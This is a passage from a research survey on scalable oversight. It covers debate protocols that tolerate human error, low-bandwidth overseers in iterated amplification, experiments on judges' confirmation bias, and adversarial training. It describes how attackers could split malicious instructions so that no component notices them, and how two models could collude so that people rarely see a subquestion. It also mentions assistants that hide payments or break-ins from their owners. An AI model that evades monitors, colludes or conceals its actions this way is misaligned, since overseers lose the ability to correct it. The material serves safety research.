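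In cryptography, "security amplification" means combining weakly secure schemes into a strongly secure one. For example, a sender can split a message into 20 random-looking parts, all needed to read it, and encrypt each with its own key. An attacker with an independent 50% chance of breaking each encryption has about a one-in-a-million chance of reading the message. A proof must also cover attackers who work on all the parts together.

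The aim is similar to Christiano's, but the defender has a much easier task here. The attacker has to break every part, whereas one corrupted answer may be enough to spoil the output of a decomposed system. The sender also picks the keys independently, while copies of a model share their weaknesses.

### A debater who may overwrite answers

If nobody can disguise the questions, another option is to accept only conclusions that would still hold if some answers were wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute proposes a way to do this in debate, a method he introduced in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei.

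Irving starts from a large calculation that consults people, usually a tree with a question for a person at the end of each branch. The whole tree is too large to run, so two AI debaters argue over the result, and people answer only the questions that the argument reaches. The usual theory assumes that the full calculation would be safe despite people's mistakes, including those they make consistently. Irving considers this a strong assumption. He would rather start with a calculation that is safe when people answer correctly, and change the debate so that it tolerates some errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

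In his protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob first selects a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

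Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite ten answers. If Alice can point to 11 separate test results, any one of which would prove that a bridge is safe, at least one survives. If her case depends on a single engineer's judgment, Bob can win by overwriting it.

The rule protects against human error because Bob can select the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. A false statement that would have won only through people's mistakes then loses. But Alice also loses when she defends a true statement with a fragile argument. Unlike a vote, the protocol does not need errors to be random or independent, and they can even all favor the same side, as long as there are few enough of them.

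Real debaters have limited abilities, and Bob cannot select a set of questions he cannot describe efficiently. Irving's intuition is that something meaningful would still hold for such debaters, but he is not confident.

In practice, Bob's set is far too large to write down, since it requires a yes or no for every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the main question is known but before the debate begins. The system asks Cliff whether Bob may overwrite an answer, then restores the saved state so that one ruling cannot affect the next. Alice and Bob can both anticipate how Cliff will rule.

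Developers can check that Cliff stays within the limit by giving him random questions and counting how many he rejects. This takes no human judgment. If the limit is 1%, a copy that really rejects 2% will reject about 200 of 10,000 questions instead of 100, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

The weakness of this version is that Cliff must work out in advance which answers will matter, perhaps across an enormous tree. It might be possible to build up Cliff's rulings gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but Irving does not know how to do that, because different branches can lead to the same questions.

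### Which questions the error rate covers

People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally receive and on far more of the questions that a debate produces. Irving calls the first distribution of questions natural and the second induced. Debaters trained for a long time might steer people towards strange questions, mostly from the 1% that people get wrong. If half of the questions in a debate came from that 1%, people would answer at least half of the debate's questions wrongly, even though the assumption of a 1% error rate on the natural distribution would still be true.

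Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural one. In either case, as Irving says, the error rate remains an assumption.

The self-correcting program avoids this problem. Its random number ensures that P receives inputs spread evenly over the full range, whatever the attacker asks, so an error rate measured on that range stays valid. In a debate, however, the debaters choose what people see, and training rewards them for choosing whatever wins. An error rate measured on people's ordinary work may therefore be of little use. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents that do safety research to make errors unlike those of human researchers, and to produce some arguments that people cannot evaluate at all.

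Wei Dai asked Irving how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be open to experimental testing, but many of the most important questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and comparing these with the ordinary ones gives some idea of the error rate if the distribution of questions is known. Otherwise, developers can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly, though Irving admitted that this approach "isn't amazing".

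The second approach gives no guarantee, because developers set ε low enough to keep the system useful. If people are wrong on 3% of questions but the system stops being useful once ε passes 1%, the developers will choose an ε too low to protect them.

Wei Dai's other objection, which is harder to answer, was to ask what kinds of questions have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors. He offered a pessimistic analogy in which the people are replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The programs relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer and stay far below the limit. Alice then wins only if she can prove her case without the oracle. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε.

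The analogy seems to apply to any specialised subject. Much less than 1% of the questions people ask one another are about sepsis, so if Bob could overwrite 1% of everyday answers, he could overwrite every answer about sepsis. Developers could prevent this by measuring ε only on medical questions, or only on questions about sepsis. But as subjects get narrower, people's error rates are less well known, and some are more likely to be very high. The protocol needs a set of questions narrow enough to limit Bob but familiar enough that people's error rate on them is known to be low.

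### Spot checks on a robust calculation

Debate also requires two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a method that needs only one untrusted model, called the prover, if the calculation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers it receives are changed. This fraction is measured over the questions asked during the calculation, so an error rate on everyday questions is irrelevant.

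The prover does the whole calculation and lists every question with the answer it expects from a person. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the prover from changing any entry later. The prover then uses an established cryptographic method to prove that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them with a real person.

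If ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 questions, whether the calculation contains ten thousand or a million. If more than 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 200 has at most a 13.5% chance of missing all of them. Checking 1,000 entries lowers that chance to about one in 23,000. Honest mistakes by people do no harm if they affect at most a fraction ε of the questions in the calculation.

As with self-correction, algebra greatly reduces the checking needed. If all the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, one random check is enough, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be put into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgment can.

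Another group proved in 2025 that no method of this type works for every calculation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues reply that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that one mistake can overturn does not mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rewording questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

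This suggestion helps with slips, but not with questions that most people get wrong. According to UK AISI, the biases of human judges are highly correlated across judges and over time. An attacker who writes the input to the calculation can also influence which questions it includes, and may be able to fill it with ones that most people get wrong.

Chen and colleagues leave it to future research to find out which realistic tasks are robust enough. Their method also requires the verifier to have an exact description of the calculation, which rules out tasks that people do not know how to do. Amplification has an advantage here because people can decide how to split a question as they go, but the proof cannot apply without a fixed description of the work.

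### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

An experiment on human judges shows how systematic their errors can be. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated the probability that each was right. They then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and gave a new estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate.

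Roughly half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from 74% for the others. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all of its answers without any research.

Seeing GPT-4's answer and doing research helped overall. In the group without the list of suggested research questions, it roughly tripled the odds participants placed on the correct answer. But on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the research made them more confident in the wrong answer, when careful checking should on average have made them less confident. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as confirmation. For GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions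 were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

The errors depended much more on the question than on the person. In the researchers' statistical model, which measures confidence in the correct answer on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants. Some of the variation between questions reflects ordinary differences in difficulty. Still, these figures suggest that changing the participant would affect the results less than changing the question, so asking more people would correct fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent.

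An earlier experiment by the same team supported the same conclusion. In it, 192 people each answered four questions and could talk with the older GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The other participants were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model.

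Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to simple procedures and non-expert judges, and reveal little about better methods such as multi-turn debate. Everyone in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing research, so it is unclear how much of the misplaced confidence came from that answer and how much from misleading sources. Nobody attacked the participants or instructed GPT-4 to deceive them.

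Irving's protocol can tolerate systematic errors, but only if they are rare. In this experiment people were wrong about a quarter of the time. If ε had to be that high, Bob could overwrite a quarter of all answers, and few arguments would hold up. The self-correction method works only if fewer than a quarter of inputs are bad, so a program with the same error rate would be slightly too unreliable for it. The questions were deliberately difficult, and expert judges would presumably do better.

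Recchia and colleagues think that judges should ideally not know which answer the model favours, and warn that even guessing what a generally reliable model would say may bias a judge. A component that receives one small question with no surrounding material might come closer to this ideal, because it has less information for guessing which answer the rest of the system favours, but it would also have less information for answering the question.

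## What is lost when each component sees little

A component that reads only a few words is hard to attack, but it may know too little to do its job. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) warned that discussions of Christiano's scheme could easily confuse two kinds of overseer. People tend to find the scheme plausible because they imagine an overseer who reads a great deal, but Christiano's hopes for its security depended on one who reads very little.

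### A few words at a time

The first kind, which Saunders calls a high-bandwidth overseer, is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for each task. She can read as much of the input as time allows and look at whatever her helpers send back. The main requirement is that she is trying to be helpful. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs that belong to a fixed, finite set. This limit also applies to her helpers' answers, since otherwise a helper who had read an attack could pass it up the tree. She can still send anything outside the set to other copies of herself, as long as she doesn't look at it.

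Christiano felt fairly safe with 10⁸ possible inputs and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders converted these numbers into quantities that are easier to picture.

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any grey pixels in 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

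The figures for typical English hold only for very predictable text, with less than three bits of information per word. A shorter sentence with an unusual name could easily fall outside the set. If the overseer had to handle arbitrary phrases, the smaller set could not even include all phrases as long as "not playing solitaire".

If the set of inputs is finite, developers could in principle show the person every input, record what she does each time, and use the resulting lookup table in her place. Its entries would mostly be instructions, such as which two subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

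Writing out a table of 100 million entries would be a large but conceivable project. A table of 10³⁰ entries would take about 30 trillion years, even for a machine that wrote a billion entries a second. For tables too large to write out, Saunders imagined a safety team that writes a manual on how to split up questions, trains workers to follow it and monitors their work. The worker is then a compressed version of the table, much as a trained translator replaces an impossibly long list of translated sentences.

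In both cases the system's safety comes mostly from the team that designed the table or the manual, and much less from the worker's good intentions. Saunders thought it would be hard to trust a system that relied only on hiring well-meaning people and giving each of them a question, because a large enough group might accidentally hand control to an unsafe process.

Part of amplification's appeal was that a model would learn from people how to reason, and so would pick up common sense that nobody had to write down. With a low-bandwidth overseer, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the model then learns the explicit version. Researchers again have to foresee the important mistakes before they build the system. In return, they can check the overseer's table of responses entry by entry and add thousands of entries that test whether something has gone wrong. A table is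 also more consistent than a person, but a wrong entry gives a wrong answer every time a question reaches it, and an attacker may be able to steer questions there.

### Skills that need the whole sentence

The most obvious loss is skill. Wei Dai's translator cannot explain how she translates, so her skill is no use to a group in which nobody may read a whole sentence. Christiano accepted this loss, but in *Universality and security amplification* he asks whether the remaining "impoverished overseer" is still universal, meaning that large enough groups of her copies could become arbitrarily capable.

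A group can be universal without knowing any French, as long as it has a sound way of learning it. One test for universality is to imagine that the person had never studied French and ask whether enough copies of her could work out how to learn it.

If the overseer is universal, the simple questions she can answer form what Christiano calls a core for reasoning. Some core must exist if people are universal, since it could consist of every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. It is much less clear whether there is a core small enough to check, and Christiano thought that finding one would require a better understanding of intelligence. He gave about even odds that amplification, if it worked well, would use an explicit core that people understood rather than a messy one learned from people.

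Christiano needs a core whose copies can reach any level of ability through steps that people would endorse. This is a much stronger requirement than that the group can carry out any computation, since that would include the disguised program in Langlois's objection.

Christiano's later attempt to define universality ran into a related difficulty. The definition compares what a group knows with what some process inside it knows, so it needs someone to judge the comparison. If the judge is a person with all her knowledge, a group of restricted copies of her will fail, because it has lost some of what she knows. Christiano therefore considered judging the group as someone who also lacks that knowledge would. He compared this to being convinced that an AI system would look safe to a version of you who knew little chemistry. The system might still cause a disaster that any chemist could have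 predicted, but he thought you should be fairly happy with the assurance. He admitted that the approach risks assuming what it is meant to show, because someone still has to decide whether the restricted point of view is good enough.

Christiano had some evidence that recognising a picture can be split into smaller tasks, though it looks like another skill that needs the whole input. By the time Saunders wrote, Christiano had played three rounds of a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters argue about an image that the judge can't see. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first supports the claim with a simpler one, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The argument continues until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that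 the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could classify the image by working through the same claims from the bottom up.

The judge needs to read very little. If each round of the argument narrows the dispute to a quarter of the remaining area, ten rounds are enough to narrow a million-pixel image to one pixel. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei tested an automated version with images of handwritten digits in their 2018 work on debate. When the judge, a program, saw only six pixels of each image, it identified 59.4% of the digits without a debate and 88.9% when two competing programs chose the pixels. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

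These results are encouraging about skill but are weaker evidence about security, because the debaters see the whole image. An image that could corrupt anyone who saw all of it would still corrupt the debaters, even though the judge would be safe. Amplification has no debaters, so the components have to find the important features without any of them seeing the whole image.

The game also requires people to say how one picture differs from another. A commenter on Saunders's account gave the example of photographs of two people who look alike. Their friends can reliably tell them apart by small differences in facial features or face shape, but cannot say from memory what those differences are.

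When nobody can explain a skill, a group can sometimes use a search instead. Where a mathematician would find a proof through a flash of insight, the group can generate a huge number of candidates and check each one. But a search this large may turn up a candidate that fools the checkers before it turns up a correct one. Christiano acknowledged this and thought the important question was whether a group whose members read very little can check candidates securely. Checking may well be easier to split among members than invention. A formal proof consists of small steps that people can check separately, but a business plan doesn't.

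The lost skills also matter because developers compete. A critic in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems* pointed out that a rival could use the same scheme with larger pieces and get a better translator. On this view, amplification can be safe or match the best systems, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular training methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. He considered copying human expertise a separate problem, since any system that learns from corruptible people faces the same risk. This division of the research is reasonable, but it would not help a developer who was losing customers to the rival.

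### Understanding what somebody wants

Wei Dai extended the translation example to corrigibility. People who try to be helpful draw on a great deal of knowledge that they can't put into words. They form a picture of the person they are helping, use it to interpret her request, and balance what she asked for against what she values and her need to stay in control. If this knowledge works like the translator's, helpers can apply it only when they see the request in context, and a group that splits the request into tiny pieces would lose that knowledge.

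Suppose a user writes, "Cancel everything with Sam this week." An assistant who knows her would realise she means the colleague she has just argued with, not her husband, who is also called Sam. A component that reads only "cancel everything with [a]" would look up the name and cancel her wedding anniversary plans with her husband. It might not notice that the request was ambiguous. Wei Dai expected such a system to take language too literally and to misread requests without realising it. Christiano awarded $5,000, half of the prize money, for this argument and the surrounding discussion.

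Christiano answered that misunderstanding a user is different from working against her. Wei Dai had imagined a user who asks an AI system to make some money, and a system that breaks into her bank undetected because it doesn't know she would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and an easy one to avoid. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew she would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the means by which people usually correct it. Both require the system to do something specific, so Christiano thought developers could plausibly prevent them even in a system that was bad at many things.

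He planned to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, find out whether this was enough for the system's mistakes to shrink over time, and make the system competent enough to benefit. He thought Wei Dai's argument was most relevant to the competence requirement.

This distinction limits what security amplification can guarantee, however. Someone who impersonates the user and asks the assistant for her bank details may get them from components that are all trying to help her. *Universality and security amplification* would not count this as an attack, because no component has turned against anyone, but the user still loses her money. If narrow inputs make components worse at telling who is asking and why, they may protect the group's intentions while making the group easier to deceive.

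Christiano agreed with Wei Dai that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors in its picture of the user, but he hoped that larger groups built from the core would be able to. Saunders suggested that a community of researchers could do much of the work in advance, spending years preparing the training for each type of question, so that the worker who receives a question would not have to spot the ambiguity alone in 15 minutes.

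Wei Dai thought this sounded like writing a program and having people run it by hand, as "human transistors". If researchers could describe so precisely how to understand a user, Dai reasoned, they might as well program a computer to do it. Christiano gave two reasons for involving people anyway. First, the method might be far too slow to run directly, but repeated amplification and distillation could train a fast model to approximate it. Second, even a person who sees only small inputs can respond to them more flexibly than hand-coded rules can.

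The group could instead learn about people from outside, by reading books or asking human advisers, but this brings back the original problem. An attack may corrupt an adviser who sees large pieces of the input, and the group will then learn from her corrupted advice. But an adviser who sees only small pieces can't use the knowledge the group needs from her. Wei Dai saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

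He also worried that, until the group had learned enough, it would have to refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano was not convinced that such a system would be more dangerous than a person, because an assistant's danger depends on many things besides how well it understands the user. Neither of them could point to a test of this. The argument remains a serious objection to the idea that a low-bandwidth group would be useful early on, but a weaker one to the idea that it could eventually become useful.

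### Dangers that no single component can see

Saunders pointed out that components with little information may fail to notice a malicious input. He was responding to the possibility of a disguised program, but the problem is more general. Suppose that one letter in a thousand is malicious, and that a certain letter has ten sentences, each twice as likely to appear in a malicious letter as in an innocent one. A component that reads one of the sentences should put the chance of malice at about 1 in 500, which is too low to justify an alarm. If the sentences are independent evidence, someone who reads all ten should put it at about 50%, because together they multiply the odds of malice by 1,024.

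The group can recover this judgment if each component reports its degree of suspicion as a number and another component combines the numbers. If components may answer only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", all ten will answer "not suspicious" and the evidence is lost. An attacker who knows that the group will split the letter can spread the warning signs thinly so that no component flags its part.

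Combining numbers does not help when the pieces are dangerous only together. One sentence might ask an assistant to copy its notes into a certain folder, and another, much later, might ask it to make that folder public. Each request is ordinary on its own. Comparing every pair of sentences would take the group 45 comparisons for ten sentences and 499,500 for a thousand. If an attack used three sentences, there would be about 166 million combinations to check in a thousand sentences. The group would have to guess which to check, and an attacker would look for one it was unlikely to choose.

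Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had made a broader version of this objection. In his view, an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands. Christiano had described to him a group of people who each work for one day and pass questions to one another by telephone, though none of them has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering messages in Chinese, a language he doesn't understand. The man cannot use the messages to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky argued that, in the same way, good people who each carry out one step of a computation cannot make its result good.

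Letting the workers depart from the rules would not help much, because they could not tell when to do so. His example was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He imagined clever workers who start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their single day. He could not see how a long series of them would invent the method unless they were unknowingly running a program that did the inventing. And if none of them understood the method, none could tell whether the group was using it to do good or harm.

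Yudkowsky also described how such a group might be attacked from inside. If the group ran a search for outputs its members approved of, and the search became much smarter than they were, he would expect it to find ways to manipulate them, because people "are not secure systems". Giving each member less to read would make manipulation harder, but each member would also know less about what the search was doing.

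Christiano agreed that good members can carry out a harmful search, and that amplification fails if such searches are the only way it can make a group more capable. But he thought a group turns harmful when some process in it optimises for the wrong thing, not merely because no member sees the whole. The task, in his view, is therefore to build groups that become more capable without such processes. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be split up, and Christiano wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their predictions would differ and running the experiment.

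An overview can be divided among several people. Christiano replied to a similar worry about scientific theories that a group can hold a theory in pieces, with one member responsible for each part and others able to ask about it. He thought that anything people can write down formally can be distributed this way. A sceptic in the same discussion feared that members would spend all their time catching up. If a scientist needs a week to absorb what others have found, and works for only a week, she will add nothing before a colleague replaces her and starts again. Christiano answered that the group can be extremely slow, because distillation will later train a fast model to reproduce its conclusions. Slowness is therefore a smaller problem for amplification than for an ordinary organisation, but it remains unclear how a member would know which part of the theory to ask about.

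A system could keep some overview by using both kinds of overseer. A commenter on Saunders's account suggested building a group of people who can read widely and asking it to design the core of reasoning for a group that reads narrowly. The first group would do only one job, so fewer things could go wrong. If one call in 10¹⁷ is corrupted and a single corrupted call ruins the result, a group that makes 10¹⁵ calls will fail about 1% of the time, while one that makes 10²⁰ will almost certainly fail. The first group would also take its question from its own developers and would not have to read messages from strangers. But if it were corrupted, its design might contain the attack and corrupt the people who check it.

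Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood how little the overseer could read. He still thought experiments with high-bandwidth overseers were worthwhile. If people can't split a task even when each has 15 minutes and can read freely, they won't be able to split it into pieces of a few words. High-bandwidth groups might also become secure by other means, such as training the final model to behave well on its worst inputs.

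### Judging one step, answering one subquestion

In an experiment it described in 2020, Ought tested whether people can judge an argument without seeing all of it. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound. The group could reject an argument if anyone found a faulty step.

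Judging each step in isolation exposed some of the false claims, because the arguments for them contained steps that looked implausible on their own. But participants often disagreed about which steps were sound, and Ought considered the method brittle even though the arguments had only one to five steps. Such disagreement does more damage as arguments get longer. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound steps, a sound argument of five steps is accepted 59% of the time, while one of 50 steps is accepted about once in 200 attempts. Having several judges vote on each step would help if their mistakes were random, but not if a step looked wrong to anyone who hadn't read the rest of the argument.

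The participants had to judge ordinary language about a text they could not see, so the experiment fairly tested the skill that Christiano needed for handling unreasonably persuasive arguments. It equally supports his guess that people can sometimes judge arguments in pieces and his fear that they may have to go back to reading them whole. But the arguments were far simpler than any a highly intelligent attacker would write.

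A 2023 experiment with language models gave somewhat better results. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model split questions into subquestions and answer each in a separate context, where it could not see the original question or the other subquestions. They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes its reasoning as one continuous text. They also added misleading material to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, or worked examples in which the right answer was always option A.

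Splitting the questions made the model's answers less sensitive to the misleading material. It also made the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary questions, though still more accurate than when it answered with no written reasoning. A suggested answer is a very mild form of attack, but the result fits the reasoning behind meta-execution, since a call that never receives a suggestion cannot follow it. The design gave only partial protection, because one call still received the whole question in order to split it up, and a stronger attack could have targeted that call.

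The Towers of Hanoi test by Meyerson and colleagues in 2025 came much closer to low-bandwidth oversight, although they did not describe it that way. Each call read only the position of the 20 disks, apart from the fixed strategy and the previous move. The disks have about 3.5 billion possible positions, which puts the inputs near the safer end of Christiano's range.

The error-free run shows that very narrow inputs can sustain a very long piece of work. But the puzzle was unusually suitable, because one short line describes everything a player needs to know about its current state. People had also supplied the strategy, so the calls did not have to discover it, and a short program could have replaced them. The experiment therefore resembles Saunders's lookup table, with the difficult thinking done before the first call. A group that had to translate a letter, or decide whether its sender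 was honest, would first have to find a strategy that works on a few words at a time.

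## Adversarial training inside a decomposed system

Splitting a task can keep a bad input away from the components that would fail on it, but it doesn't make those components less fragile. Adversarial training is meant to do that. Developers search for inputs that make a model fail, often using a second model called the adversary, and then train the first model to behave well on those inputs.

Developers can search for weaknesses in several parts of a decomposed system. They can attack whoever answers the simplest questions, as in Christiano's proposed search of 100 million base queries. A weakness there is serious because copies of the same person or model work throughout the tree, and *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* warns that the first corrupted agent may try to spread the attack to the others. Developers can also attack the distilled model, which may fail on inputs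 that the slow group would have handled well, and then have the group judge the results. Finally, developers can put the adversary inside the tree, where it predicts which subquestion will get a bad answer.

### Which failures to search for

In February 2018 Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a model handles an unfamiliar input badly. It may behave erratically or do what the sender of the input wants, such as paying a forged invoice. In a malign failure, the model stays competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. For example, an assistant might start hiding payments from its owner for its own purposes. Christiano wanted a guarantee only against malign failures, which he thought were less likely than benign ones. He doubted that anyone could or needed to eliminate benign failures in the worst case.

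The line between ordinary mistakes and malign failures can blur. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, a powerful search optimizes for the wrong target, which turns an ordinary mistake into a malign failure. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigibility would make the line sharper, but called this hope highly speculative.

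The distinction also leaves a gap in a decomposed system, because an attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need to turn any component against its users.

Christiano expected adversarial training to work much better with an overseer considerably smarter than the model being trained, which is what amplification is supposed to provide. Such an overseer would only have to recognise a catastrophe when it saw an input together with the model's output, not define one in advance. He suspected that safety researchers were pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

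Even a good adversary will miss some failures. Christiano described a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A day of searching would find 15 failures, and a thousand days only 25. Because the world is far more complicated than any training procedure, it will eventually expose failures that the search missed. One reader objected that the adversary has to find every way the model could cause a catastrophe, while the model needs to happen upon only one. The reader added that developers would struggle to know when the search had succeeded.

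Christiano suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier. Developers could amplify the adversary by having many copies search together. They could also give it interpretability tools, methods for working out what a model's internal activity represents. With these, the adversary could succeed by making the model think in a way that would lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. Developers could also let it alter the model's internal computation directly, instead of finding an input that produced the same change. This last method needs limits, because an adversary with complete control can make any model fail.

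If developers repeatedly use interpretability tools to find failures inside a model and train them away, they may be left with the failures those tools can't reveal. Christiano thought developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

A proof that no bad input exists would be better than any search, and amplification might help developers get one. If they had a trusted model of the person at the base of the tree, they could build a trusted model of the whole group and verify each distilled model against it. The same reader pointed out that most verification methods query their standard of correctness an enormous number of times, and each query here would require running a slow group. Christiano replied that the overhead might be modest if the property to verify was easy for a model to satisfy.

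### An adversary that chooses the subquestion

In 2019, Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed putting an adversary inside the tree. His *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification) uses the adversary mainly to decide where a person's limited time should go.

1. The system takes a question from the training set, or from an adversary that generates questions.
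2. A person either answers it or splits it into two subquestions.
3. The model answers both subquestions, and the adversary predicts how good each answer is.
4. The system accepts the answer with the higher predicted quality and sends the other subquestion back to step 2, where a person deals with it. Random noise in the scores keeps the choice from always going the same way.
5. The person combines the two answers into one, or asks two more subquestions, which go back to step 3.

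The model trains on the answers the system produces, and the adversary trains on how far the model's own answers fell short of them. Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the person splits it into one question about the steel and one about the ground. If the adversary predicts that the model will answer well about the steel and poorly about the ground, the system accepts the model's answer about the steel and the person works on the question about the ground. If every question splits in two, a tree of 20 levels contains 1,048,575 questions, but people work on only the 20 along one path.

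The same method can trace an error after training. A distilled model gives its answer in one step, but if it has learned to match a tree of its own calls, developers can unfold that tree and look for the mistake. If a perfect adversary points out the faulty branch at each level, the number of questions to check grows with the logarithm of the tree's size. An adversary that picks the right branch nine times in ten gets all 19 choices in the 20-level tree right only about 14% of the time. An adversary also can't point to a faulty branch if both subquestions have good answers and the mistake was failing to ask a third.

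Hubinger's main aim was to save human effort. The benefit for security is less certain, because the adversary learns where the model tends to go wrong on the questions that come up in training. An attacker's message may lead to subquestions unlike any of those, and the adversary's predictions about them could be worthless. Having an adversary write some of the questions in step 1 would help, to the extent that it can anticipate what an attacker would send.

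Rohin Shah suggested a simpler version. In Hubinger's procedure, exactly one of the two subquestions always goes to a person, even if the model has answered both well or both badly. Shah would decide separately for each subquestion, so a person could receive neither, one or both. Subquestion i would go to a person with probability f(Sᵢ), where Sᵢ is the adversary's score for the model's answer and f turns scores into probabilities. This also makes separate distillation and iteration steps unnecessary, because the model trains throughout and people stop answering the subquestions it handles well enough.

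The amount of human work in Shah's version depends heavily on f. If each subquestion in a deep tree goes to a person with probability 0.3, people handle an average of 2.5 questions for each top-level question. At 0.45 they handle 10, and at 0.5 or above the number grows with the depth of the tree. Hubinger agreed that Shah's change was probably a good idea, but noted that the adversary's scores would be very poor at first, so developers would have to adjust the threshold during training.

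Hubinger warned that his proposal was not a way to build a safe advanced AI system, and that the adversary might make amplification less safe. If either model becomes much stronger than the other, the scores stop being useful. He suggested letting each model call the other for help.

If both models had goals that differed from their training objectives, they might also cooperate to ensure that a person almost never saw a certain subquestion. The random noise in step 4 would not prevent this. With the type of noise Hubinger chose, a subquestion that scores 10 points higher than the other reaches a person only about once in 22,000 times.

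*PROVE* (2026) suggests that training can reduce a simpler form of collusion. It tested pairs of language-model agents that could accept something with or without consulting a log. When neither agent had been trained to rely on verified evidence, an agent accepted without the log in 72.5% of its verdicts. An agent with that training did so in 8.5%, even with an untrained partner. But those agents had a log to check, whereas in Hubinger's case the two models would be cooperating to stop people from collecting the evidence.

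### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Some failures occur only in situations that an adversary can't construct in full detail, such as future events. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe such a situation instead. The description is called a pseudo-input, and training that uses these descriptions is called relaxed adversarial training.

The set of allowed descriptions needs limits. "An input that contains a certain phrase" is a fair pseudo-input, because a good model can behave well on every such input. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because it assumes the failure that the adversary is supposed to find. Christiano wanted a set of descriptions on which a model could fairly easily avoid behaving unacceptably, but in which an adversary could easily find a failure if there was one. Unacceptable behaviour here means something like deceiving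 the overseer, while honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are acceptable.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger turned this into a penalty that a model M tries to reduce during training. The overseer is Amp(M), a person who can consult M. It describes a situation α in which M seems likely to behave unacceptably, and estimates two probabilities:

penalty = P(α occurs in use) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given α).

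Suppose α is "the message mentions a bank transfer". If the overseer expects this in 10% of messages and thinks M would behave unacceptably in 2% of those, the penalty is 0.002. A situation that comes up once in a million messages, but in which M would almost certainly misbehave, adds only about 0.000001. Rare or far-fetched descriptions therefore add little to the penalty, and developers no longer have to decide exactly which ones to allow. Hubinger acknowledged that much of the difficulty had moved from finding the situation to estimating the probabilities.

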